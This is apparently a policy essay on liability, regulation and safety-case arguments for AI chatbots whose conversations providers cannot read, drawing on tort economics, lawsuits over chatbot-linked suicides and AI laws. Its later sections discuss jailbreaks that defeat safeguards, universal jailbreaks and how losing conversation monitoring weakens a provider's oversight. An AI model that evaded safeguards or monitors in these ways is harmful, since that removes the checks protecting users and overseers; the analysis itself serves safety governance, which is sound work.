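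That answer works better for some claims than for others. The Raines allege that OpenAI had a blocking tool and used it for copyright but not for self-harm. A jury can assess that claim because both sides' experts can test ChatGPT with and without the tool. If a plaintiff instead claims that different training data would have produced a more cautious model, the experts can't test that model until somebody trains it, and it might behave worse in ways neither side has thought to test. A design claim against a sealed service is therefore most credible when it concerns a separate part that the provider could have added or adjusted, such as a classifier, threshold, age check or reporting button.

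## Regulation before release or liability after harm

A court can judge a chatbot's design only after someone has been hurt, connected the injury to the chatbot and sued. *Ex post liability*, or payment for harm after it occurs, therefore depends on injured people being able to bring good cases. *Ex ante regulation* sets rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as required tests or a minimum standard for a filter. Economists have compared the two since the 1970s, and sealing a service so that no one can read its conversations changes several of the quantities they compare.

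Donald Wittman's *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (1977) treats the choice mainly as a question of whether it is cheaper for the state to monitor inputs, such as how fast people drive, or outputs, such as the collisions they cause. Monitoring outputs lets the police ignore most drivers and each driver choose how to be careful, but it works badly when harm is hard to see or trace. For a chatbot, the inputs are its training, filters, thresholds and tests, and the outputs are what it tells people and what happens to them. When no one can read the conversations, the inputs are about as easy to check as before but the outputs are much harder, so Wittman's reasoning favours regulation.

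### Four factors for a sealed service

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, widened the comparison to four factors in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a journal in 1984): who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

A company usually knows its product and its costs better than an agency does. This is a reason to prefer liability, which lets the company choose its precautions and makes it pay if it chooses badly. Sealing conversations weakens that reason, because the company no longer knows how often its filters fail in real use. But the agency is no better informed than before, and would still have to ask the company for its thresholds and test results. This factor therefore moves only modestly towards regulation.

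The chance of escaping suit rises much more when no one can read the conversations. Injurers tend to escape when harm is spread thinly, appears years later or is hard to attribute, and harm from a conversation that left no record is very hard to attribute. Adam Raine's parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. After an Incognito chat, a family might never learn that there had been a conversation, and a stranger whom a user attacked would be even less likely to find out. Services with readable conversations are instead becoming more likely to be sued, in cases that depend heavily on transcripts. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes law firms building practices around AI suicide cases, and two legal groups filing seven suits against OpenAI in one November.

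Administrative cost normally favours liability too, since courts do nothing until someone is hurt, while an agency must examine safe products along with dangerous ones. The difference is smaller here because few companies run large chatbots, and one examination of a design covers every conversation held under it. Each lawsuit also costs more, because experts have no log to read and must question a preserved copy of the model. Sealing conversations would also reduce total spending on litigation by preventing suits from starting, but that reduction should not count as a saving.

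Sealing conversations may let a defect go unnoticed for longer, so more claims build up before anyone finds it. It does not directly change the company's ability to pay them.

### How losing the logs weakens the incentive

Suppose each serious failure of a chatbot causes $10 million in harm, and half the victims can prove their cases from the service's logs when its conversations can be read. The company then expects to pay 0.5 × $10 million, or $5 million, per failure, so a precaution that costs $2 million for each failure it prevents is well worth taking.

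Now suppose that the company seals the service and only one victim in ten can prove a case. Expected liability falls to $1 million per harm, so the same precaution costs the company twice what it saves. The victims still lose $10 million per harm, so leaving out the precaution causes a net loss of $8 million for every harm it would have prevented. Nobody has measured either proportion, but the precaution pays for itself for the company only if at least 20 percent of victims can win.

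That calculation assumes that the company pays whether or not it was careless. A negligence rule gives it a little more reason to be careful, because a careful company owes nothing for the harms it fails to prevent. If the precaution costs $6 million a year and cuts the number of harms from five to two, the company avoids paying for three harms under strict liability and all five under negligence. The proportion of victims who must win compensation for the company to break even on the precaution falls from 20 percent to 12 percent, which is still above one in ten. The extra incentive also disappears if courts require proof that the missing precaution would have prevented the particular injury.

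Christakis and Swire suggest that users could presumably save sealed sessions on their own devices. If a saved copy is as convincing as a company log, half the victims who have one can win their cases, compared with a tenth of those who don't. If a share *k* of victims have copies, the overall success rate is 0.1 + 0.4*k*. The precaution becomes worth taking again when one victim in four has a copy, because the success rate then reaches 20 percent.

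One in four may be too high an estimate. People save a chat when they think they will want it later, and someone in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to be collecting evidence. A person planning an attack has good reason to delete everything. Screenshots are also easy to fake, and a provider with no record cannot show that one is false. The provider could have the enclave sign each reply, so that an expert could check whether a saved copy is genuine. But users would lose some deniability, since anyone who obtained the copy could also prove it was genuine.

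### Multiplying the damages

When injurers often escape liability, the textbook remedy is to charge more to those who are caught. Polinsky and Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998) sets the award at the harm divided by the probability that the injurer will have to pay. If one victim in ten wins, the award for a $10 million harm should be $10 million ÷ 0.1, or $100 million. American courts could award the extra as punitive damages, on top of the compensatory damages that cover the victim's loss.

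| Award to a successful victim | Ratio of punitive to compensatory damages | Expected liability per harm |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | None | $1 million |
| $20 million | 1 to 1 | $2 million |
| $50 million | 4 to 1 | $5 million |
| $100 million | 9 to 1 | $10 million |

An award of $50 million would restore the incentive that existed with logs, but US Supreme Court rulings make it uncertain that such an award would stand. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional, and that the limit might be about 1 to 1 where compensatory damages are already substantial. At 1 to 1, the company expects to pay $2 million per harm, the same amount the precaution costs. The Court had said in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect, which would support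 a larger award here. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who are not in the case. Charging one defendant for the nine victims who could not sue looks close to what that ruling forbids.

A more basic difficulty is that sealed conversations leave plaintiffs less evidence to support punitive damages. These damages generally require worse conduct than carelessness, and California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Plaintiffs often look for that evidence in what a company knew and ignored.

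Setting the multiplier also requires knowing the true success rate of claims, which nobody can observe. If that rate is one in twenty, a tenfold award restores only half of the incentive. A tenfold award is also worth ten times as much to someone with a fabricated screenshot, which makes the provider's lack of records more dangerous to the provider. Juries could use the multiplier to restore some of the lost deterrence in egregious cases, but it is not a dependable substitute for the logs.

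### When the company cannot pay

Large damages awards have no effect on a company that cannot pay them, which economists call "judgment-proof". Character.AI has become the obvious example. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after settling *Garcia* and other families' suits. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes Character.AI's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

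Lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company described legal costs in its filings as a contributor, but the business as unsustainable even without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, took from the chief executive's declaration. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

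Character.AI had little left to pay for harms when it went bankrupt, which matters for deterrence. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the company's debts at more than $50 million. Disney's opening bid was $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. In early December, a buyer won the platform itself with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval, as the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Three harms of $10 million each would use up nearly all the money from that sale, even if no other creditor had a claim on it.

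Victims cannot count on the buyer to compensate them either. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent bankruptcy law allows. After such a sale, people with old claims generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the buyer, who runs the product free of those claims. Courts make exceptions. In 2016 a federal appeals court let some owners of General Motors cars sue the reorganised company over faulty ignition switches, because the old company had known of the defect and had not given them proper notice of the sale. Someone hurt in a sealed chat would find that argument harder to make, because the provider might truthfully say it knew of no defect.

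A company that expects to be unable to pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. If it has $20 million and a defect could produce $100 million in claims, it can lose only $20 million. Sealing conversations weakens this incentive further by making the company less likely to pay at all. If that chance is one in ten, its expected loss is $2 million, compared with $10 million if it could pay the claims in full. The limit on assets hardly matters for Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, but it would matter a great deal for a start-up selling an AI companion with sealed conversations.

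The same company's history also offers some evidence that liability works. Fortune (2026) reports that in October 2025, as lawsuits mounted, Character.AI announced a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18 and introduced an age-verification system. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating chatbots and children at the time, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. Still, when sued by families who had transcripts, the company gave up some user activity for safety even though it was losing money every month.

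Compulsory liability insurance is one response to companies that cannot pay damages, and *In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016), a law review reply to a defence of ex ante rules, discusses it in a separate part. An insurer with enough capital covers the company's liability and charges more for a riskier design. An insurer setting a premium for a sealed service would have few past claims to use and could not audit conversations. It would have to assess the design from tests and documents, much as a regulator would.

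### Using both together

Economists once tended to treat regulation and liability as alternatives and recommend the cheaper one. The threat of a lawsuit is cheaper for a homeowner felling a tree, and rules are cheaper for air pollution. But governments had long combined the two. American drug makers, for example, must test a medicine before selling it and can still be sued afterwards. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) explained that a combination can be better because companies do not know in advance how much care a court will require. This problem exists even when every victim sues and every company can pay.

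An earlier version of the article, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), gives the derivation. Let *x* be a company's level of precaution, C(x) its cost, and A(x) the expected cost of accidents. R(x) is the probability that a court will later find *x* too low, and q(x) is the probability density of the legal standard at *x*. Society wants to minimise C(x) + A(x), which gives an ideal level x*. The company instead minimises C(x) + A(x)R(x), because it pays only if the court finds it careless. At x*, the slope of the company's total cost is

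C′(x*)[1 − R(x*)] − A(x*)q(x*).

If this is positive, the company would save money by being less careful than x*, and if it is negative, the company takes more care than x*. The first term reflects the accidents the company won't have to pay for, and the second reflects the benefit of reducing its chance of being found careless.

Suppose precaution is measured in millions of dollars, so that C′ is 1, and expected accident costs at x* are $10 million. Suppose also that the company thinks the legal standard is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range centred on x*, so that R(x*) is one half. If the range is $4 million wide, q is 0.25 and the slope is 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, so the company takes too much care. If it is $40 million wide, q is 0.025 and the slope is 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25, so the company takes too little. Companies tend to be too cautious when legal standards are clear and not cautious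 enough when they are very vague. Kolstad and colleagues give new technologies such as genetic engineering as an example of where standards are vague. The standard for chatbots in 2026 seems at least as uncertain, since courts still disagree about whether chatbots are products.

Kolstad and colleagues deliberately left out the chance of escaping suit, which Shavell had already analysed. Adding it, with *p* as the probability that a victim can prove a case, changes the slope to C′(x*)[1 − pR(x*)] − pA(x*)q(x*). In the narrow range, where the standard is fairly clear, the slope with logs and *p* at one half is 0.75 − 1.25 = −0.5, so the company is still careful enough. Without logs, and with *p* at one tenth, the slope is 0.95 − 0.25 = +0.7, so the company takes too little care. Clearer case law would therefore not by itself give a sealed provider enough incentive to be careful.

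The article's most surprising result is that the regulatory standard should be below the ideal level of care, x*, when companies can also be sued. The threat of suit pushes companies above the minimum, and a minimum at x* would push them too far. The standard should equal x* only where there is no liability or no chance of a judgment. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later found that the proof needed a mild extra premise, which they supplied. For a sealed service, the chance of a judgment is small, so a regulator should set the minimum closer to x*. A lower minimum that relies on the courts to induce further care suits readable services better.

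The risk of death is another reason to use both regulation and liability. D'Antoni and Tabbach show in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* that negligence liability alone can be inefficient when compensation is only partial, as it is for death or serious injury, and when potential victims can affect their own exposure. Both conditions hold for a chatbot that people consult in a crisis. But a required filter does not compensate a bereaved family, and *Product Liability and Regulation* treats compensation as a separate aim from controlling risk.

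### The case against rules set in advance

Regulators lack the knowledge to set the right standard for each firm. An agency that cannot tell dangerous firms from safe ones sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, treats this lack of knowledge as the main defect of regulation. The main defects of liability, in his model, are that firms may escape suit or be unable to pay for the harm they cause.

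Suppose one chatbot helps with recipes and another offers companionship, and a stricter suicide filter would cost each provider $4 million a year. The filter would prevent an average of 0.1 harms a year in the recipe service, worth $1 million, and two a year in the companion service, worth $20 million. Only the companion service should have the filter, because the recipe service would spend more on it than the prevented harm is worth.

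| Arrangement | Recipe service adds the filter | Companion service adds the filter | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, half of victims can prove a case | No | Yes | $16 million |
| Liability, one in ten can prove a case | No | No | $0 |
| One rule for both services | Yes | Yes | $13 million |

Liability works better than the rule when conversations can be read, because each company acts on its own risk. Once they are sealed, even a clumsy rule is worth $13 million a year more than liability alone. That figure depends on the regulator having chosen a filter that works. A useless filter would waste $8 million a year, and it might take a long time for anyone to notice because the conversations are sealed.

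Rules also become outdated. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, the draft barely covered general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add a chapter on them. A rule naming a particular classifier or test could be obsolete within a year. A rule that requires a result, such as a maximum miss rate on a test, should last longer, but the agency would have to keep updating the test.

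Compliance can become mere paperwork, too. If a law requires companies to write a safety plan and punishes them for departing from it, cautious lawyers will advise them to promise little. Companies can also design products to pass the inspection. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software detected the test and turned up the pollution controls. The cheating came to light after researchers measured exhaust on the road. Regulators of a sealed chatbot could test it in the laboratory but could not observe its conversations with users. This seems the most serious objection to relying on pre-release rules for such services. It is a reason for better tests and some form of privacy-preserving counting more than for a return to liability, which has lost even more of the evidence it relies on.

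### Whether approval should end the lawsuit

If a regulator examined a chatbot before release, the provider would want the approval to protect it from jury verdicts. American law on medical products sometimes grants this protection and sometimes doesn't. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst during a heart procedure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the device premarket approval, a process that took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application. Congress had barred states from imposing device safety "requirements" that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that "requirements" include duties under ordinary tort law, so the patient's design claims failed. Patients can still sue if a manufacturer departs from what the FDA approved.

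*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) reached the opposite result for drugs. Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method, and the Court upheld her award against the manufacturer. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but Congress had passed no similar bar on lawsuits over prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. The Court stressed that the manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times and that the FDA has limited resources to monitor the thousands of drugs on the market. Lawsuits can also uncover hazards that neither the manufacturer nor the FDA knew about at approval.

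A sealed chatbot is more like the drug than the device in that its provider can change it at any time. A bar on suits would be easier to defend if it protected only the exact version the agency had examined, and only against claims about risks the agency had tested. Even then, sealed chatbots would differ from medical devices, whose makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, which can withdraw its approval. A provider that cannot read its chatbot's conversations would have far fewer to report. If approval also stopped lawsuits, the agency would lose one of its remaining ways to discover its own mistakes.

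The best argument for barring liability when a company has met a safety standard is that courts err. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that unpredictable litigation discourages useful activity, especially when society gains more from the activity than the company does. They conclude that meeting a safety standard should prevent liability entirely in some situations and only reduce the penalty in others. Private access to advice on embarrassing illnesses may well benefit society more than it benefits the company, and a jury is more likely to err without a transcript.

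Reducing the penalty is an attractive compromise, and some states, including Ohio and New Jersey, already limit punitive damages for FDA-approved drugs. For a sealed service, however, this would weaken punitive damages, the one tool that might make up for victims who cannot sue. Full protection would be justified only if the agency had set its standard near the ideal level of care and could detect failures afterwards. No existing AI law comes close to meeting those conditions, so the usual American rule applies. Under section 4 of the Third Restatement, a product that breaks a safety rule is defective as to the risks the rule addresses, while compliance is evidence in the company's favour but is not conclusive.

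### What the law now requires before release

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for models like Muse Spark on the developer. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires a provider to be able to read conversations, although the duty to report incidents is less useful when the provider rarely hears of them.

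The Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further on monitoring. Signatories write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model before release. They also agree to gather information after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and privacy-preserving logging, all of which a sealed service could use. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties.

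The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark students' exams, are less compatible with sealing. Providers must build these systems to record events automatically, keep the logs under their control, and systematically collect performance data throughout each system's life. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). General chatbots mostly fall outside the high-risk category. A company selling a sealed system for a high-risk use would probably need to leave the logs with its customer.

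California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the most duties on those earning over $500 million a year. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must release a report on each new model that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a chatbot that encouraged individual suicides for years would not qualify. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but a company that cannot read its model's conversations will discover fewer incidents.

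New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with the governor brought the law closer to California's disclosure model, though with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours.

SB 243, a second California law, addresses the harms behind most of the lawsuits. Operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many referrals they made. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A service built like Incognito Chat, as Meta has described it, could make the referrals but could not count them unless Meta added an anonymous counter. Forgetting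 each session makes counting difficult, but it might also exempt a provider from the reporting requirement. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, so Meta might argue that the law doesn't apply to Incognito Chat.

All these state laws have faced pressure from Washington. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and called for a federal statute to override many of them, with an exception for child safety. An executive order cannot displace a state statute, but an act of Congress could. After *Riegel*, a clause barring state "requirements" for AI models might also bar negligence and design-defect suits unless Congress expressly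 preserved them. Losing those suits would remove a strong deterrent for providers of readable services and a weak one for providers of sealed services. Unless the same act set a federal standard for release, the provider of a sealed service would then have little legal reason to take the $2 million precaution.

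## Writing the safety argument when monitoring is not available

When no one can read a chatbot's conversations, a regulator or court has to judge its safety from the documents the provider can produce. Aviation and nuclear engineers normally present such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers have begun to use safety cases too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star", but its guidelines cover training runs, not conversations with users. Feakins (2026) argues in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers should adopt more of the older industries' methods.

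*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example of a safety argument for chatbots. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The paper describes an imaginary developer that logs suspicious requests and has people review the worst cases.

### From the top claim down to the evidence

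A safety case starts with one top claim, such as "this chatbot adds no more than a tolerable amount of risk". The writer splits it into sub-claims that would together make it true, and keeps splitting until a test result or an expert's judgement can support each one. The writer also looks for doubts that would undermine each sub-claim, which safety engineers call *defeaters*. If a defeater goes unanswered, the case no longer supports that sub-claim or any claim that depends on it.

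One sub-claim in the example is that the people who tested the safeguards are better at beating them than a typical attacker. The developer can defend this sub-claim without reading users' conversations. Its evidence is that it hires testers for their record at this work and pays them for succeeding. One possible defeater is that the testers own shares in the company and would profit if the model passes, so the developer hires people with no such stake. Another is that testers might get bored, so the developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest.

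Clymer and colleagues follow the five steps in AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and then judges whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Being unable to read conversations weakens the fourth step most.

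### Models too weak to need monitoring

The simplest safety case is that the model couldn't do the harm even if it tried. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case, as opposed to one that relies on controls. Testers can take a version of the model that answers everything, remove the filters, and set it the tasks an attacker would need help with. If it gives no more useful help than a search engine would, it doesn't matter who uses it or what they ask, so the argument works equally well when the provider can't read the conversations.

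The argument requires the tests to have revealed everything the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better prompting and added tools can later reveal more. If users of a sealed service found such a method, the provider would take longer to find out.

Models have also improved. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025), OpenAI said it would treat that product as highly capable in biology and chemistry and activate the matching safeguards. Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Both GPT-6.2 models, launched in November, are rated "High" for biology and "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).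 Meta can't use the argument for biological weapons in Incognito Chat either, because it rated Muse Spark as likely "high risk" before safeguards. The argument might still work for a small model running on a phone.

A provider could argue that attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues compare the risk with that in a world where that chatbot alone was never released, so a chatbot no one can monitor adds little risk if an equally capable model is already free to download. OpenAI's biological tier instead compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so a provider can't use newer models to make this argument. The fixed baseline seems safer, because if every provider measures itself against the others, each can truthfully claim to add little risk while the total keeps rising.

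The argument that a model is too weak to cause harm also covers only harms that take skill. A weak model is more likely than a strong one to give bad medical advice or mishandle a conversation with a suicidal user.

### The argument when the provider can read conversations

Once an unfiltered model would help an attacker, the provider has to show that its safeguards keep the risk down. The developer in the example trains its model to refuse harmful requests and uses classifiers to block and log harmful prompts and responses. It also checks identities at sign-up, bans persistent offenders and reports the worst to the police. It pays for reports of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get past the safeguards, and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours to resist new ones.

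To measure all this, experts write a set of harmful requests that covers one path to harm, and testers try to get useful answers. The developer records how long each tester takes. If an attacker with an unfiltered model completes *Q* requests a day, then *r* requests take r/Q days. The safeguards add E(r) days of work. An attacker facing the safeguards therefore needs r/Q + E(r) days to get as far as an attacker without them gets in r/Q days:

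p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here *p* is the chance of success after a given time, with safeguards (post) and without them (pre). The developer combines *p* with estimates of how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would do. It then subtracts the damage it would expect without the chatbot.

Suppose a plan requires 90 useful answers, and an unfiltered model would provide three a day, so the plan would take 30 days. Getting past the filters adds 60 days and getting around repeated bans adds 30, for a total of 120. Suppose also that ten people a year try, one would persist for 120 days, and anyone who gets all 90 answers has a 5 percent chance of success. The expected number of successes is then 0.05 a year. If experts would expect 0.02 without the chatbot, the chatbot adds 0.03. If the tolerable limit is 0.05, the added risk is below it and the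 safety case succeeds.

The developer also has to keep the safety argument true after release. Testers keep looking for weaknesses in the safeguards, and if the developer predicts from their results that the risk will exceed the limit, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which someone releases a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a one-month repair was fast enough.

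Real companies use monitoring as evidence in a similar way. OpenAI's framework lists post-release monitoring among the sources for its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) names monitoring as one of the ways the company manages risk from training to release. OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* counts five current safeguard practices across the industry, of which only monitoring and access control operate on the deployed service.

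### Which branches fail after sealing

The table takes the argument one branch at a time.

| Branch of the argument | After sealing | Replacement, or smaller claim |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have found the main paths to harm | Holds at release, weaker later | Outside reports; a claim limited to the named paths |
| The filters resist skilled testers | Holds | New tests with no bans in force |
| The provider detects repeat offenders | Fails between sessions | Limits within a session, or a record kept on the phone |
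| Bans slow attackers down | Fails | Filters that take longer to beat |
| The provider repairs new holes quickly | Fails for holes that nobody reports | Continuous testing and rewards; a claim with an early expiry date |
| Real use matches the predicted failure rate | Nobody can check | Anonymous counts; a claim about test conditions only |
| The safeguards stay in place | Holds, and may be easier to prove | Attestation |

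Without bans, the attacker in the example needs 90 days instead of 120. If two of the ten would persist for 90 days, expected successes double to 0.10 a year. The chatbot then adds 0.08, which is over the limit, so the provider needs filters that take another 30 days to beat.

It can't just subtract the 30 days from its old results. In the example evaluation, testers lose time whenever the service would have banned them, so they have a reason to avoid crude attempts. On a sealed service, attackers can make as many crude attempts as the rate limit allows, so they may get past the filters sooner. Testers have to repeat the evaluation under those conditions.

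A provider that can't read conversations can still check identities at sign-up, but it won't learn from the chats whom it should have kept out. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who break the rules may lose access. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and ended with the company banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. A provider that can't read conversations could find the same posts, but couldn't use its chats to trace them to an account.

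A provider that runs the servers can still replace a faulty filter within a month, but it would have difficulty knowing that the filter is faulty. In the simulation, repairs take one of the three months available, which leaves two for someone to notice the jailbreak. A sealed service would start closer to the limit, so it would probably have less time.

The hypothetical developer learns of jailbreaks from its output classifiers, from the internet and from people claiming rewards for reporting them. When conversations are sealed, the provider no longer gets the classifiers' reports. It will probably still hear in time about a jailbreak that spreads publicly, but it may never hear about one that a few people keep to themselves. The provider should therefore claim only that it will fix jailbreaks within a month of *learning* about them, and the safety case should expire after a short period,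 with fresh tests before each renewal. In an emergency, the provider can switch the service off for everyone, but it can't identify the people using the jailbreak.

Suppose a provider predicts from tests that its filters will miss one harmful request in 1,000, but reviewers who can read the service's conversations find that the filters miss ten in 1,000. The safety argument contains an error, perhaps because the test requests were too obvious. A provider that cannot read conversations would not have the reviewers' figure, so it would continue to believe the prediction.

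The lack of monitoring weakens the safety argument much less for weapons than for common harms. Clymer and colleagues already rely on expert judgement for the number of attackers, their persistence and the choice of test requests, and they call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Live monitoring wouldn't settle those numbers either, because serious attempts are so rare. Common harms are different because a service that could read its conversations could count them.

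For some harms, the safety argument has no good replacement for monitoring. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may control influence operations and similar manipulation better than evaluations before release. A provider that agrees but cannot read conversations should leave manipulation out of its top claim and say so.

### Writing a claim that evidence could contradict

"Incognito Chat is safe" is too vague to disprove by testing. A usable claim specifies the harm, the user, the tolerable rate and the period. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm partly by deaths and financial losses, with much the same figures as California's SB 53. Clymer and colleagues define their attacker as a "novice" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Narrow definitions like these limit what the provider has proved, so a safety argument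 about this novice would not cover a trained microbiologist.

The provider of a sealed service should state its safety claim as a failure rate per relevant conversation, and give its guess about the number of those conversations separately so that a regulator can challenge it. The number of failures is the number of relevant conversations multiplied by the share that go wrong, and tests can estimate only the share. OpenAI, which can read ChatGPT conversations, estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A sealed provider has no such figure. If 100,000 conversations a month involve suicidal thoughts and one in 1,000 goes badly, there are 100 failures a month. If privacy attracts five times as many of these conversations, there are 500, although the model is no worse.

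A claim also needs to state the conditions that would end it early. OpenAI documents the foreseeable circumstances in which its justification for releasing a model might stop holding. For a sealed service, these circumstances should include a change of model, a published jailbreak and a run of similar user complaints.

Here are claims of this kind for three different harms. The rates are only illustrations, because tests cannot determine how much harm to tolerate.

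| Harm | Claim for the six months after release |
|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | The service adds no more than 0.025 expected successful attacks by novices with under $30,000 |
| Failing a suicidal user | When an adult mentions suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encourages suicide, describes a method or fails to offer help in at most 1 conversation in 1,000 |
| Bad medical advice | At most 1 in 200 answers to adults' common health questions contains an error likely to delay urgent care or cause a harmful dose |

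### Different evidence for each harm

A user who wants a model's help with a biological weapon will try to defeat its safeguards. Success would be so rare and so terrible that nobody can wait for data on outcomes, so the evidence has to come from skilled testers and from experts' estimates of what attackers would do.

Outside testers can do much of this before release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) tested versions of the model with different safeguards switched off. With the separate biological classifiers disabled, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would not have shown how rarely the early version refused without the classifiers.

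That work took SecureBio 18 days, from first access to final report, and didn't require users' conversations. An assessor of a sealed service should insist on the same layer-by-layer testing, because after release nobody could see whether a single layer was providing all the protection. Even if every request was refused in one test, that doesn't show how many days a determined attacker would need, and the claim in the table depends on that number.

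A suicidal user is usually not attacking the system. The danger may emerge slowly from ambiguous remarks, and a conversation can end in a death within one evening, so a promise to fix faults within a month does little to protect the user. Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of safety case is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm. Banning the user would be useless or harmful, and a bare refusal can also be a failure.

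The provider needs scenarios written with clinicians, played out over many turns and graded on whether the chatbot responded well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on mental-health tests with simulated users, separate from its general test of health answers. When conversations are sealed, the provider cannot compare such simulations with real ones, and staff cannot step in. Volunteers who agree to share their chats, and crisis-line workers who know how people talk, can help make the simulations more realistic. The provider should then claim safety only for the kinds of conversation it tested.

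Bad medical advice is the easiest of these harms to assess without monitoring. Mistakes are common enough to count in a test of a few thousand questions, and doctors can mark the answers. The main defeater is that people may ask a private chatbot different questions, perhaps more about embarrassing problems or illegal drugs, so the test should include plenty of those. The provider should also compare the chatbot with what people would otherwise do. An error rate of 1 in 200 could be an improvement for someone who would have searched the web, but not for someone who would have phoned a doctor.

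## Setting refusal and classifier thresholds

The claims about weapons, suicide and medical advice all depend on how strict the provider makes its filters. For a classifier, the provider sets this by choosing a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. Developers face the same tradeoff when they train a model to refuse, but they can't adjust it afterwards by changing a single number.

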